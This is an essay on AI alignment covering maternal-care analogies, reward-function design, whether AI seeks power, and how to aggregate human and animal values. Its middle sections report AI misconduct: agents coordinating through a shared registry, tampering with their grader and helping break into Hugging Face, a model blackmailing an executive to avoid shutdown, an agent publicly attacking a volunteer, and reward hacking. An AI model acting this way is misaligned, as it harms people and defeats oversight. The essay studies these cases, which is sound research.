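According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard thinks a maternal AI is implausible. Human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, he argues, and computers have no hormones.

One reply is that a hormone matters because of what it does, and a program could do the same thing in another way. Byrnes defends this view about intelligence in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. If hormonal signals are necessary, he says, engineers can write virtual ones, and if a body is necessary, they can supply a robot or a simulated body. He doubts that a whole body is needed, and mentions the acclaimed Irish author and poet Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life.

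The same reply seems to work for care. The chemistry can vary even among mammals, since prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor still bonded. But to simulate a hormone, an engineer would need to know which circuits it alters and how, and nobody fully understands this in human parents. Thagard's objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about how much we don't know than as a proof that care requires living tissue.

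*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that the issue goes beyond biochemistry, because simulated emotions, unlike real care, are often strategic. A salesman may be warm until the customer signs the contract. An AI that had learned to act kindly because kindness earned rewards might stop once it found an easier way to earn them. This objection is more useful than the biochemical one because it concerns what the system would do. It would not apply to a machine that pursued people's welfare for its own sake, whatever the machine was made of and whether or not it felt anything.

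### Social instincts or chosen goals

Byrnes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do everything people can do, including founding and running a company for years without help. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he contrasts two ways to make AGI safe.

He calls the first "controlled AGI". Its designers decide what it should try to do, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and then try to give it exactly that motivation. The second is "social-instinct AGI". Researchers would work out which circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem underlie compassion and other social feelings, improve them where possible, and install them in the machine. The designers would not know the machine's specific goals, but they would trust it because they knew the process that produced those goals, much as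 we may trust a decent person without knowing what they will do next year.

Byrnes recommends working on both controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts, and points out that the two could be combined. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts because humans show that they can produce altruism at least some of the time, while nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

Both approaches depend on the reward function, which Byrnes thinks researchers have neglected. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that masters board games by practising. It becomes superb at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superb at losing if the signs are swapped. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He also thinks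 a well-intended reward function can easily go wrong. For example, a penalty for bad behaviour is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because undetected behaviour doesn't trigger it.

In the companion piece *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions don't produce ruthless power-seekers. The example is encouraging but limited, because most people live among others who are about as strong and clever as they are and can punish them. The historical record of people with great power and nobody to answer to is less encouraging.

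Nor would Byrnes copy human instincts unedited. He would leave out those behind schadenfreude, rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. In his formula for compassion and spite, r = a × f × u, the spite comes from f, which is negative for enemies. An engineer might remove it by not letting f fall below zero:

r = a × max(f, 0) × u.

The machine would become indifferent to an enemy's pain instead of enjoying it. To make the pain bother it, the engineer would have to make f positive for everyone, which is a much larger departure from human nature.

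Byrnes thinks the drives behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so engineers could turn one up beyond the human range and the other down to nothing. He expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. The desire for admiration is a difficult case because it can make people flatter, show off and compete for status, but on Byrnes's account it also helps stop them from ignoring suffering. Leaving it out of an AI might remove a reason to behave well, though an AI that had it might behave well mainly when someone was watching.

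The edited machine would also differ from any human being. It would probably not grow up in a human body and community, and it might have ten times as many simulated nerve cells as a brain could hold. Byrnes suggests that researchers may have to settle for understanding the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. We therefore couldn't predict the machine's behaviour from how people behave. We would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which Byrnes says has yet to be written.

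A loving upbringing would not by itself give an AI human values. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly from birth, and some of these animals later maimed someone. Byrnes adds that a rock raised in a loving family would not acquire human values either. A child responds to affection as it does partly because of what it inherits, and an AI would need something with the same effect.

### Heylighen's case that AI has no urge to dominate

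All this effort would be partly unnecessary if AI had no tendency to seek power. Heylighen argues that it has none, based on an account of where values come from. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources, or it dies. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms that could tell what helped this process from what threatened it. For example, an animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter avoids being poisoned. On this view, taste, pain, fear and attachment all let an animal reject bad choices before natural selection does.

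Competition for resources also gave animals a drive to acquire them and keep others away. Heylighen thinks this drive is why social animals form dominance hierarchies and why human history is full of coups and poisonings. AI systems didn't evolve under such competition. They don't maintain themselves, and if the electricity failed, they would stop without trying to restore it. Developers and users select them for usefulness, which makes them more likely to be servile than domineering. Heylighen considers servility dangerous too, because chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged some users' delusions, and some of those users have killed themselves.

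Heylighen also rejects Hinton's claim that an AI will seek control as a means to its other goals. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory generates plausible next steps, and its training text makes using human flesh as raw material wildly implausible. An agent that tried to remove every possible obstacle, from hurricanes to burrowing rodents, would face the same endless search as one that checked every sequence of moves in chess.

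The argument convincingly shows that we have no reason to expect a language model to want power the way a Roman emperor did. But an AI needn't plan for every obstacle to recognize that a particular person is about to switch it off.

Heylighen's conclusion also depends on how people choose to build AI. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes giving agents an internal drive that determines whether they continue, stop or change what they are doing. To test part of the idea, Shkolnikov simulated bacteria with tiny controllers that had no instructions to look for food. A controller's lifetime ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. In one version of the simulation, the population settled on pushing constantly backwards, which kept the bacteria near food without using their sensors. A hand-built controller that used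 the sensors did better, so selection had settled on a strategy that was not the best available.

When a change to the simulation made the trick unreliable, the controllers learned to use their sensors, and the share of time they spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. These simple controllers had nothing like a wish to dominate anyone, but the experiment shows that selection for persistence can produce purposeful behaviour that a program's designer may not have intended. Shkolnikov warns that in a larger system such a drive could carry misaligned behaviour from one task to the next.

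### What AI agents did in 2026

Agents have already caused harm without any drive of this kind. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises an incident at OpenAI that summer. The company put about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

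An independent investigation found that much of this activity had little to do with the assigned tasks. The agents were trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Some refused to take part or held back, and some helped others despite having nothing to gain themselves. Brennan and colleagues caution that these observations don't establish how the agents came to behave this way.

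Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, has long worried that models rewarded for getting high scores instead of for actually helping people may learn to game the grading. Such a model might have enough motive to seek power, even without enjoying it, if control over the grader or the people who run it would raise its score.

Heylighen accepts that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is a real problem, and that it gets worse as the pressure to maximise one measure increases. This concession weakens his case more than he allows. Developers now train agents heavily on whether they complete tasks, so a system that began by imitating human text may become more like the single-minded optimiser he considers unrealistic.

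Novels and films are full of blackmail, betrayal and machines that turn on their makers. This is another difficulty for Heylighen, who thinks training text steers models towards decent behaviour because authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable. In one test, a model learned that the company using it planned to shut it down. It reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal of serving American interests, so it should use an executive's affair as leverage. The model may only have been continuing a familiar kind of story, but that would not have made the blackmail any less harmful if the emails and the executive had been real.

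Such cases also occur outside tests. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes a case in which a human volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Teaching values without adding drives

Developers mostly try to fix such behaviour by training, without building anything like a hypothalamus. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested several training methods. They used fictional situations that gave the models a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

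They first tried training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations. This helped surprisingly little, but it helped much more when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked best for the amount of data. After drafting each answer, Claude rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

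| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The advice contained only a twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of similar situations, and it also produced the best overall score on a broader check for misbehaviour. The broader check matters more because a model could learn to pass three tests without behaving better elsewhere. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its developers trained it on situations resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

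Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The models probably did not learn specific answers from these, because the stories were not about blackmail and many just showed a character handling an awkward conversation patiently. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training also aimed to make the model harmless.

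These results are good evidence that a model can acquire fairly general values without an artificial version of CARE. But the models did not apply these values evenly. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, which is what worries Christiano.

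Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), was less encouraging. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to check why they behave well.

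Byrnes would not expect success with language models to carry over to AGI. He thinks these models behave reasonably well because they learn mostly by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn mainly from rewards. If a program such as MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, got a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever and would never start "fighting for justice". This seems right about such programs, but the best current agents learn from both imitation and rewards, and nobody knows which will matter more in their successors.

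### How copied care could fail

If engineers managed to give an AI something like a parent's care, it might favor some people over others. Parents put their own children first, sometimes at other children's expense, and Hinton's comparison doesn't specify who the baby is. If the baby is the user, a devoted AI might help a student cheat in a competition or help a company ruin its rivals. If the baby is everyone, the AI would need a kind of care that no parent has. Making it care about whoever it meets during training would not solve this either, since rats that learn to help the strains they live with may leave rats of other strains trapped.

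Look-alikes could also mislead such an AI. Inherited triggers for caring are crude, so people coo over dolls and feel sorry for cartoon animals. Parents seldom go badly wrong, because they soon learn to tell a baby from a doll. A powerful AI could make the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. Heylighen recalls a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine that has to make people happy measures its success by counting smiles and ends up filling the universe with tiny smiley faces. Similarly, a system that cared about calm voices might sedate people because that is easier than helping them.

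An AI could also recognise people correctly, want the best for them and still override their wishes. Parents do this every day, and usually should. A baby controls its mother by crying, but it doesn't decide when to go to bed or whether to be vaccinated. Adults expect to make such decisions for themselves, even unwise ones, and a grown child whose mother may find this hard to accept can move out. People would not outgrow a superintelligent AI, and might be unable to get away from it. Hinton's own remark that a benevolent AI would take control to get things done describes this failure.

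Engineers could try to prevent it by making the AI want people's approval, but it might then tell them whatever they wanted to hear. The old man on the floor needs a robot that will respect his wishes in most things but still call for help if he has broken his hip. Human parents often misjudge this balance too, by intervening too much or too little.

The last danger is that the care could change as the AI goes on learning. Brennan and colleagues study this with a model of an agent that can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct, and that learns from how often its environment rewards each. A simple version shows the effect. Suppose the agent starts with one imaginary reward on each side, and then people reward it c times for following the rule. If it next spends m rounds in a setting that rewards only the task, the probability that it follows the rule is

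P = (1 + c) / (2 + c + m).

After 98 rewards for good conduct, P is 99%. Ten rounds of task-only training lower it to 90%, so violations become about ten times as common, although the agent still usually behaves well. After 98 rounds, the agent breaks the rule half the time. If people had rewarded good conduct 998 times, reaching that point would take 998 rounds. But an agent that stored only its last 50 experiences would reach it after 25 rounds, however long its earlier training had been.

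Engineers could build in an absolute prohibition that no amount of later training would weaken. Brennan and colleagues think this makes sense where a single violation would be disastrous, but a mistaken prohibition would be just as hard to unlearn. For example, a robot that could never use force on a person might be unable to pull a child out of the road.

An inborn drive to care could help keep an AI's values from drifting, because it would go on rewarding care after the original training ended. Byrnes compares AI developers to parents whose children behave well at home, then move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit them there. He thinks an AGI's eventual conduct would depend more on its reward function and the real world than on its early training. Early training could still matter a lot if the AI did something irreversible early on, or rewrote itself to make its first desires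 permanent. Byrnes also sees a threat from competition, which he expects would put companies under pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish ones that got more done.

Exhaustion, illness and hardship can also wear down human parents' care, and a few parents abandon their children. But a parent who is tired of a crying baby can't remove the part of their hypothalamus that makes them care about the crying.

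## Which choices remain once human values have been described

Suppose researchers had mapped every emotional and motivational system that mammals share, knew what triggers each one, and could measure its activity in anyone who agreed to a scan. An engineer specifying an AI's values would then know a great deal about people's emotions and motives, but would still have to decide what the AI should do with that knowledge.

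Many researchers would rather have an AI follow the combined views of society than choose its values themselves. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who do this must still decide whose values count (which Baum calls standing), how to measure those values, and how to combine them when people disagree. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can consult anyone. Elections likewise require an earlier decision about who can vote, and women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

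Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They may want to arrive early, but the people affected by the pollution have no influence on the car's speed. In one study, a self-driving car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming, which would add up to a lot of energy across the world's roads.

A map of the brain systems people share would mainly help with measuring values. It could help an AI find out what a child or a murderer cares about, but not whether either should influence what the AI does. Deciding whose values count affects many people. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations, whose brains can't be scanned now, may vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

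Human values are hard to measure because people don't have a single consistent set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a gain of $100 in ten years is worth about $186 today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to have come from the researchers' different methods.

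Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If a car's AI observes her driving, it will drive fast, and if it asks her how she ought to drive, it will save energy. A brain scan might explain the difference, perhaps by showing that she enjoys speed and feels guilty afterwards. But the designer would still have to choose which measure to use, as with the cocaine users whose "wanting" and "liking" had separated.

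### A mother and her adult daughter

Two drives can also conflict within one person. Suppose a woman's adult daughter plans to cross a dangerous mountain range, and the mother could prevent it by refusing to lend her money. Researchers score how well each option satisfies two of the mother's drives. Protecting her daughter scores 8 on care and 2 on exploration, because the mother also wants her to see the world. Letting her go scores 3 on care and 9 on exploration. If w is how much care counts relative to exploration, each option's total is

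total = w × care + exploration.

If the two count equally, letting her go wins by 12 to 10. If care counts double, protecting her wins by 18 to 15. The options tie at 13.2 when care's weight, w, is 1.4. Adding up the scores is also only one possible way to decide.

| Rule | Protect her | Let her go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores equally | 10 | 12 | Let her go |
| Count care double | 18 | 15 | Protect her |
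| Compare only the lower score of each option | 2 | 3 | Let her go |
| Compare care, and use exploration only to break ties | 8 | 3 | Protect her |

Measuring more precisely how the mother's brain weighs the two drives would not tell the designer which weights a machine should use. A defender of grounding could say that her brain must already weigh them, since she eventually decides, and that a complete map would include the weights. Such a map would help a machine predict her decision. But she may care more about safety after reading about an accident than after a good night's sleep, so the designer would have to decide which of her weights to use. An overprotective parent's brain has weights too, and the designer might not want the machine to copy them.

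The scores also leave out whether the decision is the mother's to make. Many people think an adult may risk her own life even if her mother would be happier keeping her at home. Adding more of the mother's drives to the calculation would not capture the daughter's right to choose, because that right is not an amount of care or exploration.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for a social media moderation system that has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing it fits the aim of protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves access to an important image in the public domain but may harm the dignity of its subject, who is still alive.

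In the simplest version of Baum and Slavkovik's example, there is one consideration in favour of removing the photograph and two in favour of leaving it up. A rule that requires two favourable considerations permits only leaving it up. A rule that excludes any option with an objection against it permits neither, although the system has to do one or the other. They argue that designers can't avoid choosing such a rule by asking the public, because designers then have to choose how to combine the answers, and this can make the moral decision harder to see.

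### Conflicts that a shared base might dissolve

Sarma and Hay are more hopeful. They borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between values and positions. In their restaurant example, the friends' positions were Indian and Italian food, and their values were spice and noodles. They think many conflicts, even between cultures, may be only about positions, and that a machine much more intelligent than us might find solutions we have missed.

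This is probably true of many quarrels. The mother may not mind the journey itself as long as her daughter comes back alive, so a guide and a satellite phone could satisfy them both. But the friends in the restaurant example were lucky that one meal could provide the different things they wanted. Sharing a value doesn't help two fathers whose children need the same donated kidney, because only one child can have it, however well each father understands what the other wants.

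In other disputes, the underlying values differ. Suppose one friend is a vegetarian and the other wants lamb. If the vegetarian merely dislikes meat, the two can go to a restaurant that serves both lamb and lentils. But if she thinks it is wrong to kill lambs for food, she also objects to what her friend eats. Both may love animals and have the same emotional systems, yet they disagree about whether a lamb's life matters more than a good dinner. Sarma and Hay could reply that meat grown from cells might one day satisfy them both. That would end the quarrel over dinner, but it wouldn't settle whether her friend is wrong to eat lamb tonight.

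People also hold some values they refuse to trade for anything else. In Baum's example, one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another thinks nobody may ever stop people driving as they like. A machine that measured how strongly they held these views might find infinite strength on both sides. Designers could cap the measured strength, but this would misrepresent what both people believe.

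Even ordinary preferences may not combine into a consistent group ranking. Suppose the daughter can travel alone, travel with her brother, or stay at home, and prefers them in that order. Her father most wants her to go with her brother and least wants her to go alone. Her mother wants her to stay at home but, if she must go, would rather risk one child than two. If the three vote on each pair of options, travelling alone beats travelling with the brother, which beats staying at home, which beats travelling alone. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

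Brain scans could help compare how strongly each person feels. But if we used them to decide how much influence each person gets, someone whose PANIC/GRIEF system reacted twice as strongly might get twice as much. We might think it fairer to give everyone an equal say, or think that only the daughter should decide. Either way, we would be relying on a view about fairness or about who has standing to decide, which we could not get from the scans.

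### The claim of other mammals

The vegetarian's objection is awkward for anyone who thinks human values matter because of where they come from in the brain, since the argument for including other mammals is short.

1. What people value matters because of the emotional systems that produce it.
2. Other mammals have these systems too.
3. What other mammals value therefore matters as well.

Sarma and Hay don't argue for the first premise and can reject it. They propose using the shared systems to help a machine find out what people value, which doesn't commit them to any view about why people matter morally. A doctor can learn about human kidneys from pigs without being obliged to treat pigs. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether other animals have moral standing. Anyone who thinks human values matter because people suffer when they lose what they care about will find it hard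 to exclude other animals that suffer.

Uncertainty about whether other mammals have the relevant feelings, or how much they feel, seems a better reason to give their interests less weight than to give them none.

Another way to resist is to require an ability to respond to reasons. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) treats this ability as one mark of agency and distinguishes it from the simpler rationality of animals that pursue food, safety and mates. It has two problems as a test for standing. Newborn babies can't respond to reasons, but almost everyone thinks their interests count. The test might also include some machines, since Sekatskaya thinks current language models already respond to reasons to some degree.

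People could instead claim greater weight because they are more intelligent, but Baum points out that the same argument would give them less weight than a superintelligent AI. A more practical defence is that people will decide which AI systems to build and are more likely to support a plan that serves them. That may be true, but the same reasoning would once have justified excluding slaves.

None of these replies justifies ignoring other mammals completely. The argument for including them doesn't show that their interests should count as much as ours, but it also gives us a reason to consider animals other than mammals. If pain is what matters, a hen's pain matters whether or not she has Panksepp's seven systems. Baum describes research on fish as inconclusive and cites some evidence that even crayfish may be sentient.

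Knowledge of shared brain systems could be especially useful for working out what animals want, because we can't ask them. Baum warns that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow and would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer a cow's values from her behaviour or a brain scan. A good map of these systems would reduce the guesswork. If a cow's system for separation distress became highly active when a farmer took away her calf, a farm robot would have some reason to think the cow wanted it back.

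What the robot should do next is a separate matter. Baum fears that farm robots that learn only from people could continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some empathy. Robots that also learned from the animals might find gentler methods that produced as much food, but they might also conclude they should free the animals. People who want AI to consider animals also haven't agreed on a goal for it. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* lists possible targets, from broad principles such as compassion and fairness to more specific aims such as reducing suffering.

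### Procedures for people who disagree

Sekatskaya points out that even moral philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists don't all agree on a list of values. Gabriel thinks that finding the true moral theory wouldn't solve this problem, because its discoverers probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building the theory into powerful AI anyway would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, and considers three ways of finding them.

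One option is to look for principles that people already share, even if they accept them for different reasons. Many people support a right to protection from violence, some because they think life is sacred and others because such rights reduce harm. Brain research might explain why this protection appeals to people almost everywhere, and suggest other needs that could attract similar support. But people who agree on a word may still disagree about its meaning. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret them. The documents also underrepresented Africa and South and Central America.

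Another method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. They would need general facts about human beings, which neuroscience could supply. For example, if neuroscientists found that babies suffer lasting harm without a steady caregiver, people behind the veil would have a reason to reject cheap robot nurseries. But no fact about the brain determines what the veil should hide. If it also hid which species they would belong to, they might choose very different rules for how farms treat animals.

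The last method is to combine people's views directly, for example by voting. This could give an AI's principles legitimacy they would otherwise lack, although no voting system avoids every problem of the kind the family faced. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people could bias an AI that follows society's values by manipulating those values. Inherited drives are probably harder to change than opinions, so a map of them might help an AI notice when a campaign had turned people against their own needs, but a propagandist could also use the map to learn how to frighten people.

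*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an idealised kind of reflection, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful AI would take him to want box B. Similarly, if the mother wants to stop the journey only because she wrongly believes there are bandits in the mountains, the AI would consider what she would want if she knew the truth.

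Yudkowsky's proposal could make the most use of neuroscience, because the AI might start from a complete readout of a person's brain. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The readout shows that his real motive is hatred, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants. He also thinks human psychology includes hundreds of drives, and that an AI designed around ten principles would override everything they left out.

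But a map of the brain mainly describes what people are, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from what they, as humans, wish they were. People who reflect may reject some of their drives. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that evolutionary debunking arguments recommend drastic changes to human values, so it could matter a great deal whether people would accept those arguments after idealised reflection. Baum doubts that more reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully to the conclusion that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to decide how long people should reflect, and whether alone or together.

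To guard against bad results, Yudkowsky would require much more agreement before the AI brought about a specific future than before it prevented one, and would have it leave options open where people's wishes were unpredictable. But he would begin with the wishes of living humans and let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He suggests that people may one day regard keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, was once reasonably confident that extrapolated human values would include concern for all sentient beings, but is now unsure. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes a version that includes sentient non-humans from the start.

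In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued for a less ambitious approach. They want the people with a stake in an AI's social role to negotiate standards for that role, and the AI to follow those standards rather than simply satisfy anyone's preferences. A travel assistant might warn the daughter about the mountains and then book her ticket, without weighing her mother's desire for safety against the daughter's desire for adventure. Neuroscience could inform the standards for some roles. People negotiating standards for companion chatbots, for example, would want to know whether separation distress makes it hard for lonely users to stop talking to the chatbots.

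This approach works best when the role is good and those it affects can take part in the negotiations. Farmers, vets and shoppers could agree on standards for a robot that runs a pig farm, and study pigs' brains to find out what frightens them. But the pigs can't negotiate, so people would first have to decide whether anyone should speak for them.
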